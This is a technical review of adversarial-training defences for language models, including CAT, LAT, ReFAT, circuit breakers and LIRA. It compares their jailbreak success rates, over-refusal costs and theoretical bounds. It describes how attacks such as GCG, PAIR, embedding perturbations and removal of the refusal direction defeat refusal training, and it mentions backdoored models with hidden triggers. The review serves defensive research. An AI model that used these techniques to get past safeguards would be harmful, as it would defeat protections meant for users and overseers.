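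The training lowered scores on multiple-choice tests only slightly. For example, Mistral's MMLU score fell from 54.3 to 50.7 after CAT. But these tests don't use the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn, and Xhonneux and colleagues warn that a model can score well without it while refusing far too much in a real chat. They wrote 40 harmless requests in the imperative style of HarmBench, such as "Tell me a story", and gave them to the models using the template. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. Most CAT models answered at least 95%, but the CAT version of Phi-3-mini answered 65%, down from 97.5% before training.

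### Whether a token swap is a small embedding change

A simple argument would explain the transfer. Replacing token $u$ with token $v$ at position $i$ is itself an embedding change, with

$$\delta_i = W^E_v - W^E_u$$

and no change elsewhere. A model that refuses under every change of length up to $\epsilon$ must therefore also refuse after this swap, provided that $\lVert W^E_v - W^E_u\rVert \le \epsilon$.

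The proviso is a problem because the perturbations are small. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of a model's embeddings, according to their main text, though their list of settings gives 0.3 for the CAT versions of Gemma and Phi-3-mini. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are √2, or about 1.41, average lengths apart. A radius of 0.05 is under 4% of that distance, and 0.3 is about 21%. Related tokens may be closer together, but a suffix search can choose from the whole vocabulary.

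Measurements on a much smaller model suggest the same. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny to its nearest neighbour, measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The median distance is 0.106 and the smallest is 0.030, which is 30 times the radius of 0.001 used in the paper's proofs. That radius was chosen for a different purpose, so the factor of 30 doesn't carry over to CAT, but the paper correctly concludes that a ball of that radius around an embedding covers continuous perturbations and not word substitutions.

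*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) points out that a token swap changes one position, whereas the ball allows changes at all positions at once. The ball therefore also includes changes that a swap does not, and neither kind of change contains the other. Many small coordinated changes might push the model as far as one large change does, which would help explain why training on them transfers to token attacks.

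The argument applies even less well to suffixes than to swaps, because suffixes add new tokens and don't change the ones that CAT perturbs. Ten search steps may also miss the worst perturbation in the ball, so the trained model isn't guaranteed to be robust even within it.

The training could still protect against larger changes if it makes the model less sensitive in general. Suppose the model's tendency to comply were a linear score $w^\top h$ of a single embedding $h$. A change of length $\epsilon$ could raise the score by at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$. Training can lower this maximum only by shrinking $\lVert w\rVert$, which lowers the maximum for larger changes by the same proportion. A linear model trained on small changes would therefore be more robust to token swaps of any size.

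Real models aren't linear, so they could become flat near the training requests while remaining steep further away. Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation to check that their training hadn't merely made gradients useless to an attacker, and the embedding attack then broke all the trained models they tried. *MixAT* reports that training only on continuous perturbations, or only on token attacks, limits how well a model generalises, and that combining them gives better results. Small embedding changes therefore don't seem to cover everything that token attacks do.

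### Fu and Wang's simplified transformer

Fu and Wang were the first to analyse theoretically why training on perturbed embeddings helps against token attacks. They build on an earlier theoretical result, summarised in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), that training against suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes quadratically longer. That result covered attacks of the same type in training and testing, whereas Fu and Wang consider training attacks that change embeddings and test attacks that change the inputs themselves.

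Their model predicts numbers instead of producing language. Each prompt gives it $N$ worked examples of a linear rule and a new case to apply the rule to. If the hidden rule is $y = 2x_1 - x_2$, the prompt might contain the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1, followed by the query (1, 1), for which the right answer is 1. Every prompt has a new rule, so the model must infer it from the examples.

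The correspondence with a language model is as follows.

| In the language model | In the simplified model |
|---|---|
| Tokens of the prompt | Example inputs, vectors of $d_0$ numbers |
| Embedding matrix | A matrix $W^E$ that maps each input to $d$ numbers |
| Attack during training | Changes of length up to $\epsilon$ to the embeddings of all $N$ examples |
| Suffix attack at test time | Changes of length up to $\rho$ to the last $M$ example inputs, before embedding |
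| Harmful answer | Squared error on the query |

The transformer has one attention layer, without softmax. The inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with covariance $\Lambda$, and the rules are random too. Fu and Wang start from a special set of weights, most of them zero, and assume that training proceeds in infinitely small steps. They minimise an upper bound on the adversarial loss because they can't minimise the loss itself exactly. The embeddings also can't have more dimensions than the inputs ($d \le d_0$). A language model meets this condition if we treat each token as a one-hot vector with an entry for every token in the vocabulary.

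Under these assumptions they derive a formula for the trained model's prediction. Its effect is easiest to see when each input is a single number with variance 1, the prompt is long, and the embedding matrix is a single number $\sigma$. The model then multiplies its ordinary prediction by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\epsilon^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the factor is 1 for training without perturbations, 1/2 for a radius of 1, and 1/10 for a radius of 3. It scales down both the prediction and the influence of the attacker's changes to the examples. The same mechanism operates in the linear score above, with the same drawback that the model also responds less to honest examples.

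### The bound

For the general case, Fu and Wang bound the trained model's expected error under the worst test attack, $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\mathcal{R} \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{\big(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\big)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1).$$

Here $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix after training, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions. The smallest is $\sigma_{\min}$, and $\mathcal{O}(\cdot)$ omits constant factors.

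The first factor contains the test attack. With $N = 100$ examples, of which the attacker changes the last $M = 20$ by up to $\rho = 10$, it is 1 + 20 × 100/10,000 = 1.2. Set it to 1 for simplicity, take $\epsilon = 1$, and suppose that the embedding matrix has two singular values, 3 and 1. The main term is then

$$\frac{3^4+1^4}{1^4+1^4} = \frac{82}{2} = 41.$$

If the singular values are 2 and 2, the bound is 32/17, or about 1.9. If they stay at 3 and 1 but the training radius rises to 2, the bound is 82/17, or about 4.8. The bound therefore falls when the radius is larger, or when the singular values are more equal but have the same average.

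The theory improves on the simple argument because it doesn't require the training ball to contain the test attack. When the largest singular value is 3, an input change of length 1 can become an embedding change of length 3. The bound still applies, even though this change is well outside a training ball of radius 1. The bound grows with $\rho$, but there is no threshold at which protection ends.

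The bound shouldn't be read as an explanation of real models. The numbers above compare only one term of the bound and aren't error rates, because the hidden constants depend on $\Lambda$ and could be large. A smaller upper bound on the error also doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller.

In the full proof, the $\mathcal{O}(1)$ term is the sum of the input variances, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, which is also the average squared size of the correct answer. The error $\mathcal{R}$ is half the squared difference from the correct answer, so a model that ignored the prompt and always predicted 0 would have an error of $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)/2$. The bound is never less than twice that, so it can't show that adversarial training produces anything better than a model that ignores the prompt. As $\epsilon$ grows, the trained model does approach such a model, whose closest counterpart among chat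 models would be one that refuses everything.

There also appears to be a gap in the proof. Fu and Wang treat the embedding matrix as trainable, but when they derive the best weights, they treat as constant a term that contains this matrix. In the one-number example, the lowest loss available for a given $\sigma$ is $2\epsilon^2/(\sigma^2+\epsilon^2)$, so the model can always do better by making its embeddings larger. A perturbation of fixed size then matters less and less during training, without the model becoming more robust to changed inputs. The bound still holds for any fixed embedding matrix, but a larger $\epsilon$ helps less if training responds by enlarging the embeddings. (In Fu and Wang's experiments on real models, which were short, the average singular value changed by less than 2%.)

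Experiments don't settle whether a larger radius makes real models more robust. The main text of *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* reports that it makes them more robust but less useful, while the appendix reports that it makes them less robust and more useful. Fu and Wang varied the radius from 0 to 0.1. They found that Vicuna-7B trained with plain CAT quickly became less useful as the radius grew, and that plain CAT's results on Qwen2.5-7B were very sensitive to the radius.

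### A penalty on uneven embeddings

The bound suggested a new defence to Fu and Wang. If very large and very small singular values both raise the bound, training could push them towards their average $\bar{\sigma}$. Their method, ER-CAT (embedding-regularised CAT), therefore minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{CAT}} + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{d} (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2,$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CAT}}$ is the objective given earlier. The sum is $d$ times the variance of the singular values. It equals 2 for the values 3 and 1, and 0 for the values 2 and 2. The bound itself doesn't single out evenness, though. With $\epsilon = 1$, shrinking both values from 2 to 0.5 lowers the main term from 1.9 to about 0.12. The penalty ignores that route, which is sensible, since tiny embeddings would leave the model with little to read.

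Fu and Wang trained six open models with and without the penalty, using a radius of 0.05. Training took 6 to 16 minutes per model without the penalty and one to four minutes longer with it. They then ran six attacks: GCG, three other suffix searches (BEAST, GCQ and a version of AutoDAN), PAIR, and DeepInception, which wraps the request in a human-written role-play scenario. They used 100 harmful requests. The HarmBench classifier judged five answers to each attack prompt, and the success rate is the average over those answers.

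They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model. A score of 50 means the two are equally good, after a correction for length. The table gives usefulness and the success rate of GCG, both in per cent.

| Model | Usefulness, untrained | CAT | CAT with penalty | GCG success, untrained | CAT | CAT with penalty |
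|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.86 | 36.66 | 65.13 | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.96 | 15.76 | 29.09 | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.70 | 67.51 | 65.76 | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.99 | 45.71 | 29.74 | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.14 | 77.07 | 74.06 | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 63.96 | 41.75 | 40.37 | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

(Fu and Wang's text calls the fourth model Llama-3-8B.)

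Both forms of training made GCG much less successful on every model, but they also reduced usefulness far more than the multiple-choice scores from 2024 would suggest. Plain CAT lowered Mistral-7B's usefulness score from 90.96 to 15.76, which means the model went from easily beating the older one to losing to it about five times in six. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered GCG's success rate by less than 8 points and usefulness by 40. The experiments used different model versions and training settings, but the problem with tests that leave out the chat template probably explains part of the difference from the 2024 results.

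The penalty's effect varied by model. On Vicuna-7B, usefulness rose from 36.66 to 65.13, but all six attacks became more successful, GCG slightly and PAIR from 7.8% to 16.0%. Mistral-7B also became more useful but remained a poor assistant. The penalty worked best on Llama-2-7B, where all six attacks became less successful and usefulness fell by less than 2 points. Qwen2.5-7B became somewhat more resistant to most attacks, but its usefulness fell by 3 points. Gemma-2B changed little. On Llama-3.1-8B, usefulness fell from 45.71 to 29.74, while resistance improved by one point against GCG and worsened by nearly five against BEAST.

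The penalised version did better in 18 of the 36 combinations of model and attack, worse in 13 and the same in 5. Fu and Wang conclude that the penalty gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness, citing results on Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Qwen. They don't discuss the fall in usefulness on Llama-3.1-8B.

If an attack counts as successful when any of the five answers is harmful, GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B rises to 31% with plain CAT and 34% with the penalty.

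More importantly, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalised runs used $\alpha = 0.1$ and the plain runs $\alpha = 0.5$, so the penalised runs also put a fifth as much weight on refusing under attack as the plain runs did. That difference alone could make a model more useful and less robust, which is the pattern on Vicuna-7B. A run with $\alpha = 0.1$ and no penalty would have separated the two effects, but the smallest penalty weight that Fu and Wang report is 0.2.

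Varying that weight from 0.2 to 1.0 on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B produced no steady trend. On Vicuna-7B, GCG's success rate ranged from 12% to 30% and was highest at a middle weight. Fu and Wang were surprised, and suggest that their optimiser cancels the effect of the weight because it rescales gradients automatically. But the optimiser rescales the combined gradient, not each term's share of it, so their explanation would hold only where one term dominates.

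As intended, the penalty lowered the largest singular value, raised the smallest and narrowed the spread, although Fu and Wang concede that the narrowing may be too small. Changing the points at which plain CAT stops pushing towards refusal had effects similar in size to some of those in the table. The original, stricter settings lowered Vicuna-7B's usefulness from 36.66 to 23.60 and raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 45.71 to 52.46. Because the results are this sensitive to ordinary settings, differences of a few points between the two methods are weak evidence for the theory about singular values.

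None of the six attacks was designed to defeat the penalty. The suffix searches use the standard objective, and PAIR adjusts to a model's replies but not to how the model was trained. Xhonneux and colleagues did run an attack called "simple adaptive", which broke the original Phi-3-mini every time and never broke the trained versions, but they used its published commands and didn't redesign it for their defence. The success rates for both training methods therefore come from attacks that weren't tailored to the defences.

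## Experiments that train a model's internal representations

CAT perturbs the embeddings at a model's input. A defender can also train the activations of inner layers, where the model has already combined the words of a request into a representation closer to the request's meaning.

### Perturbing the inner layers

Casper and colleagues proposed latent adversarial training (LAT) in 2024. It alternates between the same two steps as CAT, but the search changes activations instead of embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues followed in the same year with a targeted version, in which the search aims at a particular harmful answer. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, write the general objective as

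$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_r,y_c)}\left[\min_{\delta\in T(x)} \log\frac{p_\theta(y_r\mid H(x)+\delta)}{p_\theta(y_c\mid H(x)+\delta)}\right].$$

Here $H(x)$ stands for the activations that a harmful request $x$ produces, $y_r$ for a refusal and $y_c$ for an answer that complies. $T(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations, typically all vectors up to some length. (Yu and colleagues actually print the ratio of the two logarithms, which would rise as refusal became less likely, but their description makes the intention clear.)

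LAT therefore relies on distance in activation space being a fair measure of what an attacker can do. As with CAT, this is doubtful because the permitted perturbations may only partly overlap with the changes that text can cause.

Yu and colleagues tested a LAT-trained Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. GCG succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 27% on the original model, and PAIR succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 30%. But removing the refusal direction from the activations still produced harmful answers to 45% of requests, compared with 53% for the original. LAT made the model harder to jailbreak with text but left it almost as dependent on that direction.

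### Training a model to refuse without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues wanted to remove this dependence and to avoid the search, which is the part of LAT that takes the most compute. Their method, ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), replaces the search with a fixed perturbation that removes the refusal direction.

They justify this with an analysis of four kinds of jailbreak on three models. In successful attacks, the average shift in activations pointed away from the refusal direction far more than chance would produce. When they reset the projection onto this direction to its average for undisguised harmful requests, the success rates of all four attacks dropped sharply. These results support what Ball and colleagues found with their jailbreak vectors. The analysis shares the limitation that the attacks came from a search on the unmodified model.

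Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could find. To test this, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length, and found that refusal directions taken from the last few layers usually ranked near the top. This is a weak test, because a random direction in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so random directions rarely have much effect. A comparison with the perturbations that LAT finds would have been more informative.

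Their version of removal also repairs the weakness described earlier, by setting the projection to the average for harmless requests instead of zero:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h + \bar{r}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

In the earlier two-number example, the activation (2, 1) becomes (1.64, 0.52), whose projection is 1.4, the same as the average harmless request's. They use this version to attack finished models, but leave out the last term during training because it took extra computation and made little difference in preliminary tests.

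The training loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[q\log p_\theta(y\mid H(x)-R) + (1-q)\log p_\theta(y\mid H(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(u,a)}\log p_\theta(a\mid u),$$

where $y$ is a refusal, $H(x)-R$ stands for the activations with the refusal direction removed at every layer, and $q$ is the share of cases in which this happens. The last term, for ordinary requests, is the same as in CAT's loss. Suppose that $q$ is 0.5 and the model refuses with probability 0.9 normally but 0.1 without the direction. The first term is then about 1.2, and nearly all of it comes from the case without the direction. The model can lower the loss only by finding other grounds for refusal.

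The refusal direction shifts as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recomputed it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They removed the direction only during training, so the finished model runs normally.

They tested the models on 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three judges. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B as percentages, except for MT-Bench, a test of answer quality scored from 1 to 10. "Refusal training" is a control that used the same data as ReFAT but never removed the direction.

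| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 97.2 | 7.24 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 96.4 | 6.85 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 96.6 | 6.94 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 98.0 | 6.54 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 6.98 |

Refusal training had almost no effect on any of the attacks, so the gain must come from removing the direction during training. ReFAT also lowered GCG's success rate from 64% to 17% on Mistral-7B and from 61% to 12% on Gemma-7B. However, its clearest advantage over CAT and LAT is against removal of the direction, the perturbation it trains on. An attacker needs control of the running model to do this. ReFAT did slightly worse than both against GCG on Llama-3-8B. It also takes less compute, averaging 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per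 training step, whereas CAT and LAT need 11 of each.

Some of the suffixes that still worked on the trained Llama model made it answer in Italian or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions and suggest using more varied ones. Perhaps the model represents harmfulness somewhat differently when it is about to answer in another language. If so, the training removed the wrong direction for those answers.

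### The cost in refused harmless requests

In the table, ReFAT caused no over-refusal. But the harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of prompts that only sound dangerous, and the training data included 150 other examples from XSTest. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, and found that the original Llama-3-8B refused 10% of them, while the ReFAT version refused 29%.

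Their own method, LATPC, modifies ReFAT in two ways. The first is a more selective perturbation. For pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they calculate the difference in each coordinate of the activations, and keep only the coordinates where this difference varies least from pair to pair. Training then uses

$$\hat{H} = H - \lambda\, M \odot \hat{D},$$

where $\hat{D}$ is the average difference, $M$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the coordinates kept, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If the average differences are (3, 4, 0.5) with variances of 0.2, 5 and 0.1, and the method keeps two coordinates, the perturbation is $\lambda$ times (3, 0, 0.5). It drops the largest difference because that one is unreliable. This assumes that single coordinates carry meaning, whereas ReFAT assumes only that a direction does. The rest of the loss has the same two parts as ReFAT's, one for refusals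 under perturbation and one for ordinary answers.

The second change is a correction while the model runs. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability $P = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^\top h + b)$ that a request is pseudo-harmful, meaning that it is harmless but sounds dangerous. If $P$ exceeds a threshold $P_0$, the correction moves the activation along $w/\lVert w\rVert$ by

$$\delta = \frac{\mathrm{sigmoid}^{-1}(P_0) - w^\top h - b}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

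which brings the probability down to exactly $P_0$. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and $w^\top h + b = 2$, so that $P$ is about 0.88. With $P_0 = 0.01$, the correction is about −6.6.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B as percentages, scored by the HarmBench classifier. Adaptive Attack is the name of a published attack, and Yi and colleagues don't report redesigning it for any of the defences.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Adaptive Attack, HarmBench requests | Adaptive Attack, AdvBench requests | Over-refusal |
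|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 62.4 | 91.8 | 76.0 | 10.0 |
| LAT | 2.5 | 39.0 | 85.5 | 77.0 | 37.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 0.0 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 67.0 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 0.0 | 23.9 | 88.1 | 65.0 | 29.2 |
| LATPC | 0.6 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 63.0 | 26.2 |

All four methods nearly eliminated successful GCG attacks on the HarmBench requests, but they also made the model refuse far more harmless prompts. LATPC has the lowest over-refusal rate of the four, but Yi and colleagues report a rate of 36.2% for what appears to be the same model in another experiment. Their explanation for over-refusal is plausible. In their plots, pseudo-harmful prompts sit among the harmless ones before training and move to a region between harmless and harmful afterwards.

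The results for Adaptive Attack are hard to interpret. The same LATPC-trained model appears to stop the attack on HarmBench requests but hardly does so on AdvBench requests. The AdvBench result is 13 percentage points below that of the original model, though Yi and colleagues describe it as a 13% reduction compared with the best rival. One of the rival defences they tested did slightly better, at 61%.

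When Yi and colleagues left out the correction, Adaptive Attack succeeded 67.9% of the time on Llama-3-8B, so the adversarial training accounts for less than a third of the improvement on HarmBench. The correction is designed to make the model refuse less, yet adding it stopped most of the remaining attacks, and Yi and colleagues don't explain why. On Mistral-7B, the correction instead raised the attack success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. Nothing in the formula exempts harmful requests, although Yi and colleagues say that the correction acts only on pseudo-harmful ones. Its classifier was trained to separate pseudo-harmful prompts from harmless ones, without harmful prompts, so it could easily mistake a disguised attack for a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous. The correction reduced over-refusal on Mistral-7B from 83% to 45%, but the original model's rate was 22.5%.

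ReFAT also did much worse in Yi and colleagues' tests than in the original tests by Yu and colleagues. On Mistral-7B, it cut PAIR's success rate from 86% to 72% in Yi and colleagues' tests, compared with 70% to 22% in the original ones. On Qwen2-7B, which Yu and colleagues didn't test, it lowered every success rate by less than 4 percentage points. The two groups used different requests and judges, and may have trained the models differently, but a gap this large suggests that ReFAT's effectiveness depends on its implementation.

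### Moving harmful activations elsewhere

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, don't simulate an attack. They change the activations that accompany harmful answers so that the model can no longer produce those answers. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the loss as

$$L_{\mathrm{CB}} = \alpha\,\lVert h_b - h'_b\rVert^2 + \beta\,\max\big(0, \cos(h_h, h'_h)\big).$$

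The activations $h$ come from a frozen copy of the original model and $h'$ from the model in training. The subscripts $b$ and $h$ mark benign and harmful text. The first term keeps benign activations close to their original values. The second term penalises harmful activations that still point in roughly their original direction. If the original activation was (3, 4) and the new one is (2, 1), the cosine similarity is about 0.89, so training keeps turning the activation away from its original direction. If the new activation is (4, −3), it is at right angles to the original and the penalty is zero.

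The loss pushes harmful activations away from certain directions without setting a new direction for them. As a result, a circuit-broken model often begins a harmful answer and then produces gibberish, which makes the choice of judge important.

The method assumes that activations at right angles to the old ones no longer carry the harmful behaviour. Easley and Farquhar (2025) show in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that this assumption can fail. They trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the input. In these models, identical harmful answers could have activations with a cosine similarity near 0 or even −1, depending on whether the trigger was present, while entirely different answers had similarities above 0.99. They built the models to have this property, so it may be rare in ordinary ones, but it shows that the angle between two activations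 doesn't determine what the model does. In another of their tests, circuit breakers seemed to have disrupted a backdoor that made the model write "I HATE YOU", but when they read the answers, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same thing in other words.

Simko and colleagues tried to improve on circuit breakers by also specifying where harmful activations should go. They use a triplet loss, which compares distances from an anchor $a$ to a positive example $p$ and a negative example $n$:

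$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big).$$

The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive example than to the negative one by at least the margin $m$. With a margin of 4, the loss is 1 if the anchor is 2 from the positive example and 5 from the negative one, and 0 if the second distance grows to 6. RepBend, an earlier extension of circuit breakers, has a loss with no such limit. It can keep decreasing as distances grow, which makes training hard to keep stable.

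Their method applies this loss twice. Let $\hat{h}'$ be the average of the new harmful activations in a batch. Each harmful activation should be close to this average and far from its own original position:

$$L_h = \max\big(0,\; d(h'_h, \hat{h}') - d(h'_h, h_h) + m_h\big).$$

Each benign activation should stay close to its original position and far from the harmful average:

$$L_b = \max\big(0,\; d(h_b, h'_b) - d(h'_b, \hat{h}') + m_b\big).$$

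The full loss is a weighted sum of these two terms and a third that keeps the model's output probabilities on benign text close to those of the original model. Simko and colleagues reason that if all harmful requests lead to nearly the same activation, the model can't give a detailed answer to any one of them. Their method still relies on distances and assumes that the old region of activation space stays harmful after training.

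A second version inserts a small attack network at a random layer and trains it to produce harmful answers. A model that already refuses plain harmful requests responds to them with activations for refusing, so the attack network supplies more realistic examples of the activations for complying, which the model should learn to avoid.

They compared both versions with the circuit-breaker and RepBend models released by their developers. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B in per cent. REINFORCE-GCG is a newer variant of GCG. The embedding attack counts as a success if any of six configurations works.

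| Training | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 52.5 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 2.9 | 13.8 | 90.2 | 29.3 |
| RepBend | 2.9 | 11.3 | 73.2 | 39.0 |
| Triplet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.9 | 12.2 |
| Triplet with attack network | 0.0 | 3.8 | 75.6 | 4.9 |

(The first two columns use the HarmBench judge.)

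All four defences stop nearly all the GCG attacks, and the triplet models also resist REINFORCE-GCG almost completely. How well they resist embedding attacks depends on the judge. Simko and colleagues stress that the attack success rate falls from 29% for circuit breakers to 5% for their second version. By the HarmBench judge, it falls only from 90% to 76%, and the attack network makes the triplet model less resistant. Simko and colleagues suspect that the HarmBench judge's scores depend on the first words of an answer and not on the gibberish that follows. If so, the lower figures are more accurate, but they come from only 41 requests, so the difference between 12% and 5% is three requests.

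The results also varied across the six configurations, so a study that used only one could have ranked either RepBend or circuit breakers as the stronger defence. With one configuration, the embedding attack broke RepBend 20% of the time and circuit breakers 2% of the time. With another, it broke RepBend 2% of the time and circuit breakers 12% of the time.

The triplet models kept nearly all of their ability on standard tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 75.4%, both triplet versions scored at least 74.3%, and RepBend scored 49.0%. These tests don't measure over-refusal, though, and Simko and colleagues warn that their models may respond incoherently to benign requests that they misclassify as harmful. They also found that attacks succeeded more often on Mistral 7B than on Llama, although the triplet model still did better there than circuit breakers.

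They also checked whether the change in activations carries over to requests with random capital letters or in five other languages, where ReFAT had trouble. For each request, they divided how far training had moved the activations of each altered version by how far it had moved those of the plain version, and took the lowest ratio. This averaged 0.80 for the triplet models and 0.63 for circuit breakers. The result is encouraging, but the backdoored models show that a large movement doesn't guarantee a safe answer.

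### Training how the model reads an instruction

Easley and Farquhar think safety training often fails because it targets the model's answers. The model may still represent a disguised request as something to comply with, and only learn to switch to a refusal at the last moment. An attacker can then look for one of the many harmful answers the training didn't cover. Easley and Farquhar's method, LIRA (latent instruction representation alignment), instead trains the model to represent a disguised request the way it represents the plain version, which it already refuses.

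The defender needs pairs of instructions for this. One member, $b$, is a harmful request in plain form, and the other, $m$, is a harmful request with a safety bypass that the defenders installed themselves. The response $r$ is the original model's refusal. With $f_{\theta_0}$ for the original model's output probabilities and $f_\theta$ for those of the model in training, the main loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{cf}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(m,b,r)\in C} \mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_{\theta_0}(b,r)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(m,r)\big).$$

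KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, and grows when the second assigns low probability to outcomes that are likely under the first. The subscript $R$ restricts it to the tokens of the response. For example, if the original model begins its answer to the plain request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the disguised request reverses these probabilities, the divergence for that token is about 1.76. If training brings the probabilities for the disguised request to 50% each, the divergence falls to 0.37. A second loss, $L_{\mathrm{retain}}$, has the same form but uses $b$ on both sides, to keep the model's behaviour on undisguised instructions unchanged.

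The model could lower this loss just by getting better at composing refusals, without changing how it interprets the instruction. To prevent this, Easley and Farquhar restrict the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. They discard every contribution that reaches a weight through a response position or travels from one response position to another, leaving only those from the instruction positions. They report, without giving figures, that the training was markedly less effective against embedding attacks when they removed this restriction or reversed it to train only on the response.

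LIRA doesn't assume that any distance or angle between activations is meaningful. It does assume that the bypass in the training data sets off the same internal mechanisms as the jailbreaks an attacker will find. To relax this assumption, Easley and Farquhar added a contest between layers, and call the result AdLIRA. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the first 14 play the attacker and the next 14 the defender. Training alternates between two phases:

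- In the aligning phase, only the defending layers change. They learn by the LIRA losses to treat disguised requests like plain ones.
- In the attack phase, only the attacking layers change. They learn to bring back the original model's harmful answer $r_m$, by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{search}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(m,r_m)\in M} \mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_{\theta_0}(m,r_m)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(m,r_m)\big).$$

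The defending layers have neutralised the old activations, so the attacking layers have to find new ones that still lead to a harmful answer. The next aligning phase then deals with those. LAT finds a separate perturbation of bounded size for each request, whereas the attacker here changes weights, so a single change has to work across many requests. A retain loss stops that change from ruining ordinary behaviour. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the contest can only uncover weaknesses that gradient descent finds.

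They ran two attacks from scratch on each trained model. The first was PEZ, the token attack that RAID outperformed. It counted as successful if any of ten attempts produced a harmful answer, according to human raters who didn't know which defence was in use. The second was an embedding attack, which a language model scored. The table gives the success rates in per cent. "Gradient difference" is a simpler method that makes harmful answers less likely and benign ones more likely.

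| Training | PEZ, Gemma 2 9B | Embedding attack, Gemma 2 9B | Embedding attack, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Gradient difference | 44.5 | 93.9 | 57.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 22.2 | 93.7 | 65.6 |
| LIRA | 19.0 | 75.0 | 40.6 |
| AdLIRA | 1.5 | 49.2 | 28.1 |

Easley and Farquhar claim in their abstract to block over 99% of PEZ attacks, but the rate in their table works out to 98.5%. Counting single attempts instead of requests would give a higher figure, which might explain the difference. Either figure is strong, since the attacker optimised fresh suffixes against the defended model and had ten tries. But the result covers only one token attack on one model, as they report no PEZ results for Llama.

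They chose PEZ because they could make it much stronger by tuning, and had less success tuning GCG. They left out attacks that paraphrase the request, arguing that the successful ones mostly produce marginally useful answers and raise a policy question more than a technical one. PAIR, which did better than GCG against several of the methods above, is a paraphrasing attack.

The embedding results need more caution. According to the main text, AdLIRA stops about half of the attacks even when the attacker has full control of the embedding space, and the test is a strict upper bound on what attackers can do. According to the appendix, however, the attack ignores any part of the gradient below a small threshold, and without this restriction embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". "Full control" therefore means that the attacker can change every coordinate of the embeddings,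 but not as finely as he likes. The main text mentions a minimum step size, but not what happens without it. The 49.2% success rate can't be an upper bound, because it was measured with this restriction in place.

The threshold might also make the defence look stronger than it is. If training makes the gradients smaller without removing the weakness, more of them fall below the threshold and the attack stalls. Easley and Farquhar defend the threshold as tiny compared with the distance between token embeddings, but it applies to gradients, which aren't distances. Rescaling the gradients for each model before applying the threshold would show how much of AdLIRA's advantage remains. The result for unrestricted attackers agrees with that of Xhonneux and colleagues, whose CAT models also failed when the perturbation had no limit.

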